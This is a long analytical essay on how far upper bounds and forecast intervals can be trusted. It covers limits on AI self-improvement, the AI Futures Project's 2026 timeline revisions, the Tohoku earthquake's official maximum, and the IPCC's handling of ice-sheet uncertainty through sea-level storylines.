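The time each round of improvement takes may limit how fast AI advances. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a delay between an improvement in AI and the faster research that results. Developers have to train, test and deploy a new system before it can help with the next one. With a fixed delay, the growth equation no longer reaches infinity in finite time, because the growth rate at any moment depends only on systems that existed some time earlier.

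In an invented example, take s = 0.2 and g₀ = 1 again, but let the growth rate depend on the level of A six months earlier. A thousandfold gain now takes about 4.3 years instead of 3.7, and after five years A has risen roughly 12,000-fold, which is finite but still very large. The bound also depends on how long the delay lasts. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* argues that companies can use better software almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually has to wait years for factories and construction. AI might also shorten the testing and training that cause the delay.

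Another limit comes from the parts of AI development that can't improve much further. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, rewriting it can at most double its speed. Parts that AI can't improve also limit progress. Suppose training consists of two necessary steps that each use half of the computation, and AI can reduce the computation for only one of them. Even if that step came to need none, the total would only halve, so A would double and then stop growing. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". During one, the measured s could be well above zero, and a forecaster who extrapolated from it would wrongly predict an explosion. To derive an upper bound, she would need to list every part of the process and find a limit for at least one essential part.

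Human researchers could be a bottleneck in automated AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two effects of better software: the same chips can run more AI researchers, and those researchers can take over tasks that only people could do before. In its model, no task can fully substitute for another, so the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. How long this limit lasts depends on how quickly AI takes over those tasks. The model leaves out bottlenecks in training and experimental compute.

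Compute may offer the firmest limit, since a forecaster can count chips. There is evidence that algorithmic progress has mostly helped the largest training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

C = min(A, T) · T

where C is capability and T is training compute. While A is smaller than T, better algorithms raise capability in proportion. Once A exceeds T, further improvement does nothing until the company trains with more compute, and a limit on chips becomes a limit on capability. An explosion in software would then stall at T² if training compute stopped growing.

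However, companies may have found algorithms that suit large training runs only because they were planning such runs. They had little reason to look for methods that get more out of a fixed amount of compute. If a company's supply of chips stopped growing, it would have a strong reason to have its AI researchers look for those methods, and the ceiling might then rise.

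## How often stated bounds and intervals have failed

People who give a range for a quantity they don't know usually make it too narrow. Psychologists test this by asking people for ranges they are 98% sure contain some checkable number, such as the population of Brazil. About 2% of the true values should fall outside these ranges. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of these experiments, found that typically 20% to 50% did, and called the bias toward narrow ranges "nearly universal". If the errors follow a bell curve, a 98% interval that misses 20% of the time should have been 1.8 times as wide, and one that misses half the time 3.4 times as wide.

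In *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (1969), Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa studied ranges that should contain the true value half the time. Only a third of the true values fell inside these ranges, according to a passage quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025). Assuming a bell curve, the ranges should have been about 1.6 times as wide. Alpert and Raiffa thought that telling people to widen their ranges would not be enough, because the errors varied so much between questions and between people. A planner therefore can't correct an expert's interval by multiplying it by a standard factor.

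Some of the measured overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. In their review, Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that experimenters who put a few questions to many people may include some that mislead almost everyone, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. Some data also suggest that weather forecasters are not overconfident when they give ranges for quantities such as the next day's high temperature. These forecasters had used probabilities every day for years, but the reviewers could not tell whether training, experience, special instructions or the kind of quantity explained the forecasters' success.

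Practice helped people somewhat in the few studies that tested it. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved the accuracy of geopolitical forecasts by 6–11% over four years of tournaments. But those forecasters gave probabilities of events, so the result doesn't show that training widens intervals. Someone who forecasts AI milestones years ahead also gets much less feedback than someone who forecasts tomorrow's temperature.

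### The largest earthquake off Tohoku

Experts can make similar mistakes when they estimate a maximum. In March 2011, a magnitude 9.1 earthquake struck off the Tohoku coast of Japan. Japan's official hazard map had given a maximum of around 7.7 for the area, according to *Tohoku earthquake* (Kagan and Jackson, 2011). Each whole step in magnitude multiplies an earthquake's seismic moment, which depends on how much of a fault slips and how far, by about 32. By that measure, the earthquake was about 126 times as large as the official maximum. Other researchers had published maxima of up to about 8.5 for the area, but the earthquake's seismic moment was about eight times as large as even that magnitude implies.

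Many of these estimates relied on the largest earthquakes in the historical record. Kagan and Jackson estimate that an earthquake of magnitude 9 or more happens off Tohoku about once every 350 years. If such earthquakes came at random, a 100-year record would have a 75% chance of containing none, and a 400-year record would have a 32% chance. A maximum taken from the historical record therefore tends to be too low, although the error shrinks as the record gets longer.

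Many seismologists made the problem worse by dividing faults into segments and assuming that the length or history of each segment limited its largest earthquake. One 1984 study had treated roughly the area that broke in 2011 as three separate zones. A limit on each zone does little to bound an earthquake that breaks all three at once.

Better use of the existing data would have raised the official maximum. Kagan and Jackson fitted a statistical curve to earthquakes recorded between 1977 and 2010 along the plate boundary from Japan to Kamchatka. The data put a lower limit of about 8.2, but no upper limit, on the magnitude at which large earthquakes become much rarer than the pattern of smaller ones would suggest. A few decades of records were therefore enough to show that the official maximum was too low, but not to determine the correct one.

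Kagan and Jackson prefer to estimate the upper magnitude from the movement of the Earth's plates. Over a long enough period, earthquakes have to release the motion that builds up on a fault. If small and medium earthquakes release too little of it, large ones must account for the rest. In their equations, the yearly release of seismic moment is roughly proportional to

M^(1/3)

where M is the moment at which large earthquakes start to become much rarer. Doubling the estimate of the yearly release therefore multiplies M by eight, which adds 0.6 to the magnitude.

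This method is also sensitive to its inputs. Kagan and Jackson list three that are known only roughly: the width of the part of the fault that produces earthquakes (30 to 104 kilometres), the share of plate motion that earthquakes release (50 to 100%) and the stiffness of the rock (30 to 49 gigapascals). Moving all three from the bottom of their ranges to the top would raise the estimate by about two magnitudes. Kagan's own estimate from 1997 was 8.5 to 8.7, give or take 0.3, so even the top of that range was slightly too low. By 2004, different assumptions about plate motion had helped raise the estimate to about 9.6.

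The 2004 figure shows that the warning was possible before the earthquake. At that time, general estimates of the maximum magnitude for subduction zones, where one plate slides beneath another, ranged from 8.5 to 9.6. *Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts during the Tohoku Sequence* (2012), a companion paper, reports that the maximum appeared to be statistically the same in every subduction zone studied. Evidence from other zones could therefore have shown that a zone with no magnitude 9 earthquake in its own records could still produce one. The official map was consistent with the local record, but that record was too short to establish the maximum.

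Kagan and Jackson generally avoid the term "maximum magnitude" because readers often take it to mean the largest possible earthquake, and no scientific evidence shows that larger ones are impossible. They use a "corner magnitude" instead. In one version of their curve, the rate of earthquakes at least that large is 1/e, or about 37%, of what the pattern of smaller earthquakes would predict. Above the corner magnitude, the rate drops quickly but never reaches zero.

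### Probable maximum precipitation

Dam engineers have relied on a similar upper bound for rainfall, the "probable maximum precipitation", traditionally defined as the greatest depth of rain physically possible over a given area in a given time. They often use it to design spillways large enough to carry extreme floods past dams whose failure would kill many people. To estimate it, they take the largest storms on record and calculate how much more rain those storms could have dropped in wetter air. The estimate therefore depends on which storms happened to occur while people were measuring.

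In 2024 the US National Academies proposed redefining "probable maximum precipitation" as a depth of rain that has an extremely low probability of being exceeded in any year. Engineers could then defend the number without proving that rain has a physical limit and that they have found it, but they would have to state the remaining risk. If, for example, a dam's design depth has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded each year, the chance over a century is about 1%. Among a thousand such dams in places with unrelated weather, the chance that a storm exceeds the design depth at one or more of them is almost 10% each year. Such a storm would disprove a claimed physical maximum, but the new definition allows for it.

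### Low forecasts of AI progress

AI results have exceeded forecasters' ranges within a year. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of several AI benchmarks. By mid-2022, the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was far above the top of the forecasters' interval. MATH was hard to forecast because AI systems still scored low on it in 2021.

One bad input can ruin a forecast even when the others are good. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective on Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors forecast. Cotra was close on how much companies would be willing to spend and how much computation a dollar would buy. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the actual figure was 200%, according to the retrospective. Over five years, that is the difference between a 3.7-fold improvement and a 243-fold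 one. Her figure came mainly from one paper, which measured progress on a single image-recognition task.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project has published its dates often enough to show how a group revises them. In a note added to *AI 2027* after publication, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explained that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were later. *Introducing AI 2027*, a coauthor's announcement, suggested thinking of the scenario as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning about four out of five possible futures would be slower. Kokotajlo's own median for an intelligence explosion was 2028 at the time.

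The forecasts then moved later. Around the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, a milestone that should come before any intelligence explosion, was late 2029. The forecasts moved earlier three times in 2026.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
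| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI coding had improved faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. They had estimated that the length of coding tasks AI could complete was doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo revised this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an automated coder. He had required an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three years, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough to reduce this to one year. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone shortens the expected wait by about six months.

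In August the AI Futures Project added a method based on "coding uplift", which measures how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. The simple version assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If current uplift were only 1.04, which he considered roughly the lowest plausible value, the date would be about 23 months later.

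The project's full model gave similar dates whether it used coding uplift, task length or company revenue. This agreement made Kokotajlo slightly more confident, but it was weaker support than it seemed because he had chosen the inputs for all three methods. The project acknowledged that its forecasters might have unknowingly chosen inputs that favoured their existing views, though they had mostly avoided looking at the results before choosing.

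His colleagues made allowances for what the model might have missed. Lifland moved his dates later to account for "unknown unknowns". He had done the same in 2025, when the model gave December 2028 for a similar milestone and he chose 2030, and he was glad he had. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, lowered the model's chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and its chance by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Both men treated the unknown mainly as a source of delay. Allowing for a model's mistakes should usually make early dates more likely too, unless there is a reason to expect the mistakes to go only one way.

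The August update also redefined the forecasts to assume that AI would develop as fast as was technically feasible. Earlier forecasts had been unclear on this point, and some forecasters had already been making that assumption. The revisions therefore reflect both changes of opinion and some changes in the question.

Events moved more slowly than in the *AI 2027* scenario. The project estimated their pace at about 65% of the scenario's in April and, depending on the measures used, 70–90% in August. The scenario's prediction that a Chinese company would be about six months behind the American leader held up well. Its account of mid-2026 was less accurate, because China had apparently not merged its AI projects as the scenario described. The project called its forecast of how much the public would care about AI its biggest error.

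Events moved more slowly than *AI 2027* described, but this did not refute the scenario's date. Anyone who took it as an 80th-percentile fast case should have expected events to fall behind it. The slower pace did affect later forecasts, because Kokotajlo used the pace of events relative to the scenario as a further forecasting method. An automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%.

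### The surprise of November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic led to the largest revision. Lifland and colleagues worked out that AI was making the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. METR's central estimates imply roughly the same figure, since 80% of the extra 0.9 in a 1.9-fold speed-up is about 0.7. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's model-based distribution, the most aggressive of the project's three, had given less than a 4% chance that the speed-up would be 1.7 or more by November.

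The estimate put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland's median arrival date for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that one would arrive before 2029.

To make new forecasts, the project kept only the simulated futures from its existing model that matched METR's figures. This is a standard use of Bayes's rule, and it works if some of the simulations resemble the real process. However, fewer than 4% of the simulations in Kokotajlo's distribution had reached the required speed-up. Those few could match the observation by chance and still be wrong about what comes next. The project said that its investigation of what had gone wrong with the model was "highly preliminary" and had reached no strong conclusions.

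The results depended on how strictly the forecasters filtered the simulations. Keeping only those that matched a speed-up of 1.7 in November gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May made the date later, because it ruled out many of the simulations with the fastest growth. The project's simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Even after the new evidence, the group's methods gave dates more than a year apart.

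Other forecasters had also expected less. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher whose estimates the project uses, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's thezvi post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people were surprised. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. He writes that people should have made many of these revisions months ago, but he now thinks some have gone too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%.

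He may be right that forecasters reacted slowly. A forecaster who uses all her evidence can't predict which way she will revise next, because if she could, she would revise now. Kokotajlo moved his dates earlier three times in a row. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way one time in four, so the pattern is only weak evidence that he wasn't using all his evidence.

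The outcome may also have been less extreme than it seemed. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who said the assessment "is missing too much", and reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on Anthropic while relying on its cooperation. If the true speed-up was 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.24, which is within Greenblatt's range.

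A burst of progress could also have other causes. Todd argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a single result above the trend should barely change the estimate of the trend. He notes that Anthropic had been behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index and may have just caught up. It may also have trained Claude Mythos with unusually large amounts of compute, which would bring progress forward without making later progress faster. METR later ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. But according to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

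### Overestimates of AI at work

Naam argues that well-known AI forecasts have been much too optimistic about the tasks AI can do in practice. He draws on records of OpenAI and Google staff using AI in their own work. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted the OpenAI figure upward for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The task length in the original *AI 2027* forecast was more than 100 times too long.

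Part of the gap comes from how people measure the length of a task. METR times a generally skilled programmer, and someone who already knows the subject may work up to ten times as fast. *AI 2027* acknowledges this problem. Even after a full tenfold allowance for it, the benchmark estimates are three to four times too long, and the *AI 2027* forecast is more than ten times too long.

A 100-fold error would matter less if task lengths were growing as quickly as the forecasts assumed, because it amounts to fewer than seven doublings, or just over two years of growth at one doubling every four months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend predicted, so the gap widened. The figure may understate progress, because staff choose which tasks to give to AI and may choose harder ones as AI improves.

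*AI 2027* therefore seems to have underestimated how much AI would speed up research and overestimated the length of tasks it could complete. Both errors can occur together if AI speeds up research by doing many short tasks while people handle the longer ones. In that case, task length is a weak predictor of when research will be automated, and forecasters who relied on it could not correct the problem by moving all their dates earlier or later.

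### What one miss can show

A single outcome outside an interval is weak evidence that the interval was badly made, unless that outcome was very unlikely under the forecast. Suppose a reader is unsure whether Kokotajlo's distribution was about right or too narrow. A speed-up of 1.7 or more had about a 4% chance under his distribution and, to pick an illustrative figure, a 20% chance under a wider and better one. The observation then multiplies by five the odds that his distribution was too narrow. A reader who started at 50% should move to 83%, and one who started at 10% should move to 36%. The laboratory evidence is a good reason to start nearer 50%.

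A miss is also weaker evidence of overconfidence if the forecaster made many other predictions. Someone who is well calibrated and gives a 4% chance to each of a hundred outcomes should expect about four of them to happen, so a critic who searches for her worst miss will probably find an impressive one. This is a poor defence here because the speed-up was central to the project's forecasts, but it is a reason not to treat every unexpected benchmark score as proof that forecasters are overconfident.

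Judging a forecaster's intervals takes a long record. A well-calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals miss 20% of the time, while an overconfident forecaster's might miss 40% of the time. If four or more misses on ten unrelated questions counts as overconfident, the first forecaster has a 12% chance of being misjudged and the second has a 38% chance. With fifty unrelated questions and a cutoff of fifteen misses, the chance of misjudging either one falls to about 5 or 6%.

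AI forecasts rarely cover fifty unrelated questions. If AI research speeds up unexpectedly, forecasts of benchmarks, revenue and automation can all be too low for the same reason. The three AI Futures Project forecasters share a model, so when all three were surprised in November, their errors counted as little more than one independent error. Large panels that answer many different questions, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's, could eventually supply a better record. Nobody can score forecasts of when an automated coder will arrive until it does, or until enough time has passed to rule out the earlier dates.

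A single event can refute a firm bound. The Tohoku earthquake proved the official maximum magnitude wrong, regardless of how accurate Japan's other hazard estimates were. But cases like Tohoku can't show how often bounds fail, because people study them for having failed. They also can't show how many wrong bounds are still in use. If magnitude 9 earthquakes occur about every 350 years, another century could easily have passed without one exceeding a stated maximum of 7.7.

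## How climate science came to use storylines for sea-level rise

Sea-level forecasters faced a single poorly understood feedback long before AI forecasters did. They understand most causes of sea-level rise fairly well, including the expansion of seawater as it warms and the melting of mountain glaciers. The ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica are harder to predict because their ice can slide into the sea as well as melt, and losing some of it can make the rest slide faster. Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, attribute about 29% of the rise between 1900 and 2018 to the polar ice sheets. Yet since the 1970s researchers have considered the ice sheets an especially important reason why estimates of future sea-level rise differ.

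The main worry is West Antarctica, where most of the ice sheet rests on ground below sea level and floating ice shelves hold it back. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer warned that a warmer ocean and atmosphere could destroy those shelves. He added that nobody could tell whether the models of the time were too optimistic or too pessimistic.

The IPCC's first three assessment reports treated rapid ice loss as improbable and left it out of their tables of projections. The 2001 report called a rapid response of the ice sheets during the 21st century "very unlikely", as the IPCC (2007) later recounted. Kopp and colleagues point out that these reports treated the risk as having a low probability when its probability was unknown.

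### The 0.59-metre figure

While the IPCC was preparing its Fourth Assessment Report, observers found rapid changes in the ice of Greenland, West Antarctica and the Antarctic Peninsula. These changes suggested that the ice sheets could lose more ice than the best models projected. The IPCC had to decide how to treat an observed process that it could not model.

They projected that the sea would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres between the end of the 20th century and the 2090s. To calculate this, they added up the contributions from each source. The chapter on sea level in IPCC (2007) gives these 5–95% ranges for the scenario with the highest emissions:

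| Source | Contribution by 2090–2099 (metres) |
|---|---|
| Expansion of seawater | 0.17 to 0.41 |
| Glaciers and small ice caps | 0.08 to 0.17 |
| Greenland, melting less snowfall | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Antarctica, melting less snowfall | −0.14 to −0.03 |
| Recent speed-up in ice flow, continuing unchanged | About 0 to 0.07 |
| Total | 0.26 to 0.59 |

Antarctica lowers the total because the models projected more snowfall there. The range for the total is narrower than the sum of the extremes because the uncertainties are largely independent.

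The IPCC also tried two other assumptions about ice flow. If the recent speed-up faded over the coming decades, the rise would be 0.02 metres smaller. If it grew in proportion to global temperature, the top of the range would be 0.1 to 0.2 metres higher. The IPCC could not say how likely any of the three assumptions was. In the summary for policymakers, it wrote that larger values were possible, but that it understood the ice too poorly "to assess their likelihood or provide a best estimate or an upper bound".

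The figure of 0.59 metres was the 95th percentile of model results under the highest emissions, assuming that ice would keep flowing as it had between 1993 and 2003. The heading above the published figures said they excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". *The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) says that for many readers the numbers overshadowed this warning.

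Some readers did make this mistake. Within weeks of the summary's release, the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2007) was correcting press reports of the sea-level figures and explaining that the range up to 59 centimetres was incomplete. Years later, even a climate scientist, Judith Curry, wrote in a draft article about sea-level rise that the IPCC had anticipated a "likely" rise of 18 to 59 centimetres, although the IPCC had said that it could not assess the likelihood.

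O'Reilly and her coauthors studied IPCC documents and interviewed people involved in the decision to drop a forecast of West Antarctica's ice. *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (Curry, 2012) reproduces long extracts from their work, in which they agree with the IPCC's authors that new observations were the main reason for the decision. But they think that new writing teams and the way the IPCC divided up its chapters made the uncertainty seem greater. The 2001 report had at least estimated how fast the ice could disappear over the long term, while the 2007 report gave no such estimate for West Antarctica.

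Other IPCC authors published numbers despite similar doubts. The 2007 report showed a wide spread of estimates for how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. In another volume of IPCC (2007), a different working group had medium confidence that 1–4°C of warming would melt at least part of Greenland's ice, and possibly West Antarctica's, over centuries to millennia, raising the sea by 4 to 6 metres or more. O'Reilly and her coauthors suggest that the sea-level authors could have published the range of competing estimates and stressed the disagreement among them. Curry also thought leaving the ice out did not help policymakers.

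The IPCC's wording was accurate, but people who use a forecast rarely pass all of it on. Kopp and colleagues trace how sea-level forecasts move from research papers to the IPCC, then to national or regional assessments, and finally to building codes and flood defences. The forecast gets simpler at each step, because an engineer can build a sea wall only to one height. People copy tables and figures more reliably than text, so an uncertainty stated only in a sentence below the table is easily lost.

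### How an ice cliff could collapse

The 2008 glacier-speed calculation put total sea-level rise by 2100 at between 0.8 and 2 metres. RealClimate (2008) noted that these were the highest estimates published until then. The argument for even higher estimates was based on two feedbacks in Antarctica.

The older mechanism is marine ice-sheet instability. A glacier's grounding line is the point where it leaves the sea floor and begins to float. Under much of West Antarctica, the sea floor slopes down toward the interior, so a retreating grounding line moves into deeper water, where the ice is thicker. Thicker ice flows out faster, which makes the grounding line retreat further. Ice shelves can prevent this by pushing back against the glacier.

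Marine ice-cliff instability is a proposed additional process that could remove the ice faster still:

1. Rain and meltwater fill cracks in an ice shelf, and the weight of the water forces the cracks open until the shelf breaks up.
2. The break-up leaves a cliff of grounded ice facing the open sea.
3. No water presses against the part of the cliff above the waterline. If that part is tall enough, its weight exceeds the strength of the ice, and the face collapses.
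4. The collapse exposes a new cliff further inland. If the sea floor there is deeper, the new cliff is taller and more likely to fail.

The last step holds because seawater is about 12% denser than glacier ice. Ice that rests on the seabed must stand above the waterline by at least 12% of the water's depth, or it would float. A cliff in 500 metres of water therefore rises at least 60 metres above the waterline, and one in 1,000 metres of water at least 120.

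This calculation does not show how fast the cliffs would retreat. That depends on how strong and how damaged the ice is, how quickly pieces break away, and whether the glacier thins before its cliff fails. A glacier that speeds up after losing its shelf also stretches, which can make the cliff shorter and stop the process.

In 2016 Robert DeConto and David Pollard added the collapse of ice cliffs and the break-up of ice shelves by meltwater to a model of Antarctica. *Sea level rise*, Curry's draft article on worst cases, gives their high-end estimate as more than 1.7 metres of sea-level rise by 2100 from Antarctica alone, under very high emissions. That is almost three times the top of the IPCC's 2007 range for all sources combined.

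DeConto and Pollard used ancient sea levels to set up the model, but the evidence from those periods is hard to interpret. About 125,000 years ago, the sea was probably 4 to 6 metres higher than in the 20th century. The IPCC estimated in 2007 that Greenland and other Arctic ice supplied no more than 4 metres of this, so Antarctica may have supplied some of the rest. A model in which cliffs collapse can reproduce this sea level, but that supports cliff collapse only if models without it cannot reproduce the same level.

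In 2019 Tamsin Edwards and colleagues re-examined the same model and found that it could match the ancient sea levels without cliff collapse. They projected much smaller losses for this century. In 2024 Mathieu Morlighem and colleagues doubted that West Antarctica's closely watched Thwaites Glacier would undergo runaway cliff collapse before 2100. They questioned how fast and how soon the process would happen, but did not rule it out elsewhere or later.

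Other models left the question open. A 2018 study described by Curry varied snowfall, melting beneath the ice shelves, friction under the ice and other inputs. It found that Antarctica could add more than 1.2 metres to sea level in a century, but only with unrealistically fast melting and the collapse of ice shelves around the whole continent. The most extreme combination of inputs gave 4.95 metres by 2100.

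Surveys of experts could not establish an upper bound either. One published in 2014 approached about 500 specialists and used answers from 90. Five put the possible rise by 2100 at more than 3 metres, and one of these put it at more than 6. Critics, including an IPCC author, called such values physically untenable and complained that the survey did not ask respondents to justify their answers. The IPCC's later *Ocean, Cryosphere and Sea Level Change* cites a more formal exercise from 2019, in which Jonathan Bamber and colleagues collected experts' probability estimates for ice loss.

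Central estimates were much steadier. *Evolution of 21st century sea-level projections from IPCC AR5 to AR6* found good agreement between the medians in the IPCC's 2013, 2019 and 2021 reports. A planner who needed only a central estimate could have ignored most of the dispute over ice cliffs, but someone choosing a site for a nuclear power station had to consider it because they needed to know how high the sea might rise.

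### The IPCC's two answers in 2021

For both sea level and temperature, the IPCC previously allowed for processes missing from its models by treating the models' "very likely" range as only "likely" (RealClimate, 2021). Readers can't learn from this adjustment which processes are missing or how much they could matter.

In its Sixth Assessment Report, the IPCC instead separated the processes it could assess from those it could not, and included only the first group in its "likely" ranges for 2100. ICCI, a group that campaigns to protect the world's ice, lists these ranges in *IPCC Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) Release of WG1 Report* as 0.28–0.55 metres for very low emissions, 0.44–0.76 for intermediate emissions and 0.63–1.01 for very high emissions. Alongside them, the IPCC described a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline" in which ice shelves break up earlier than expected, both Antarctic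 instabilities begin abruptly over wide areas, and Greenland loses ice faster than projected. RealClimate's *Sea level in the IPCC 6th assessment report (AR6)* quotes the resulting rise, "approaching 2 m by 2100 and 5 m by 2150", which the IPCC could not rule out if emissions were very high.

The numbers came from four sets of probability distributions. Two used groups of ice-sheet models without cliff collapse, one used a model with it, and one used the experts' judgements. The IPCC combined them in "probability boxes", which are pairs of cumulative curves like those in the earlier invented AI forecast. At any percentile, the upper end of the box is the highest value from any of the four sets. If their 83rd percentiles were 0.9, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.7 metres, for example, the upper end at that percentile would be 1.7 metres. Without the fourth set, it would be 1.3 metres.

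A probability box doesn't require weights for the methods, but someone still has to choose which methods to include. Adding a method can widen the box but never narrow it, so one extreme study can set the upper end. The IPCC dealt with this by making two boxes. It had medium confidence in the narrower one, which it used for the likely range, and low confidence in the wider one, which included cliff collapse and the experts' judgements.

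The storyline still involves probabilities, despite its name. The dashed line in an IPCC chart marks the 83rd percentile of the projections that include the poorly understood processes, according to the chart's notes. Each of the included methods therefore gives at most a 17% chance of a rise above that line, assuming very high emissions. The real chance could be higher, because all the methods could be wrong. The label "low-likelihood" is also a probability judgement, which is hard to reconcile with the admission that nobody knows how likely these processes are.

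Readers can at least compare the storyline with the present rate of sea-level rise. The Antarctic Environments Portal puts the recent rate at about 4.7 millimetres a year, more than twice the rate of the early 20th century. For the sea to be 2 metres higher in 2100 than it was around 2005, it would have to rise by an average of roughly 25 millimetres a year from now on. If the present rate continued until 2050, the sea would then have to rise by about 36 millimetres a year for the rest of the century.

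### The storyline method

Climate scientists had been using storylines for other purposes before the IPCC applied one to ice sheets. *Storylines* (Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues, 2018) uses the term for physically consistent accounts of past events or plausible future ones. Researchers try to understand what drives the events and whether those causes are plausible, without estimating a probability in advance.

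One example is a flood in the Swiss Alps in October 2011. A cold front brought two days of heavy snow. A warm front followed, with a narrow band of very moist air. Rain melted the fresh snow, and the combined water flooded two valleys and set off mudflows that blocked roads and a tunnel. The weather models missed the flood because they did not represent a small air circulation that concentrated the rain on one side of a valley.

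A researcher can change one part of this account at a time. Warmer air would carry more moisture into the mountains. Such events would probably become rarer in autumn and more common in winter. More water would run off if the winter ground were frozen, but colder snow would need more heat to melt. The researcher can then list the conditions that would make the next flood worse, even though nobody has calculated its probability.

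Shepherd and colleagues give four reasons for using storylines. First, they argue that people respond more readily to events they can picture than to statistics. In 1995 a report warned that New York's transport system was vulnerable to a hurricane. The city still opened a new subway station at South Ferry in 2009, at a cost of about $550 million, without substantial flood protection. Hurricane Sandy flooded it three years later, and it stayed closed until 2017. But studies of simulated storms persuaded the transit authority to remove signalling equipment from tunnels before Sandy arrived. Most of the subway was running again within about a week, rather than the month it might otherwise have taken.

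The same case shows a limit of the method. The studies that failed to prompt investment in flood protection described specific hypothetical storms, so they were already close to storylines. They helped the city make inexpensive emergency preparations, but it began large construction projects only after a real flood.

Storylines can also help planners work backward from a decision. Managers of water diversions from the upper Colorado River tested their system against three simulations of the regional climate. They added changes that could come with a "hotter and drier" future, such as forests lost to fire or beetles. The data needed to calculate the probability of all these things happening together rarely exist, but the managers could still see where the system would fail.

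The third reason is that storylines separate robust knowledge from guesses. Climate models consistently show that warmer air holds more moisture, but they differ on where winds and storm tracks will move. Averaging the models can produce a weak change that no single model predicts. With a separate storyline for each wind pattern, a planner can keep the well-understood effect of moisture and see how much depends on the winds. For winter storms in central Europe, the difference between the most extreme wind storylines was as large as the effect of several degrees of global warming.

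Researchers can also use storylines to explore outcomes that their models leave out. Many regional models cannot properly simulate short, intense summer downpours. British researchers studying storm drains combined theory, very detailed simulations and records from places that already have the climate Britain might get. These sources agreed on the direction of change, and engineers used the resulting scenarios in their design guidance.

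### Why the method leaves out probabilities

Shepherd and colleagues doubt that the spread of climate model results measures probability. Many of the models share the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent models would be. Scientists also have too short a record to check century-long forecasts the way meteorologists check next-day forecasts.

*Storyline approach to the construction of regional climate change information* also argues that much of the uncertainty comes from ignorance rather than chance. For example, a cliff of a given height and condition will either collapse or stand, and scientists do not know which. A percentage attached to this question expresses somebody's judgement, but readers may mistake it for a measurement. With several storylines, a user can instead ask how a flood barrier would perform in each.

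Choosing a few storylines still involves judging which futures deserve attention, and a planner deciding which ones to pay to protect against needs some idea of their relative plausibility. As a compromise, the Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection writes three storylines of increasing severity for each danger. Researchers can then describe their plausibility in words, for example by stating that at least one similar event has happened somewhere in the world.

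### High-end estimates

An engineer who accepts the ice-sheet storyline still has to decide how high to build. In the Netherlands, where rising seas threaten the country's existence, a government commission asked scientists for a deliberately cautious figure. Shepherd and colleagues report that the scientists described separately how each cause of sea-level rise might develop under extreme warming, and showed their evidence for each so that others could challenge it. When another group used a similar method and got higher numbers, the Dutch flood programme commissioned a new study of what those numbers would mean for national safety.

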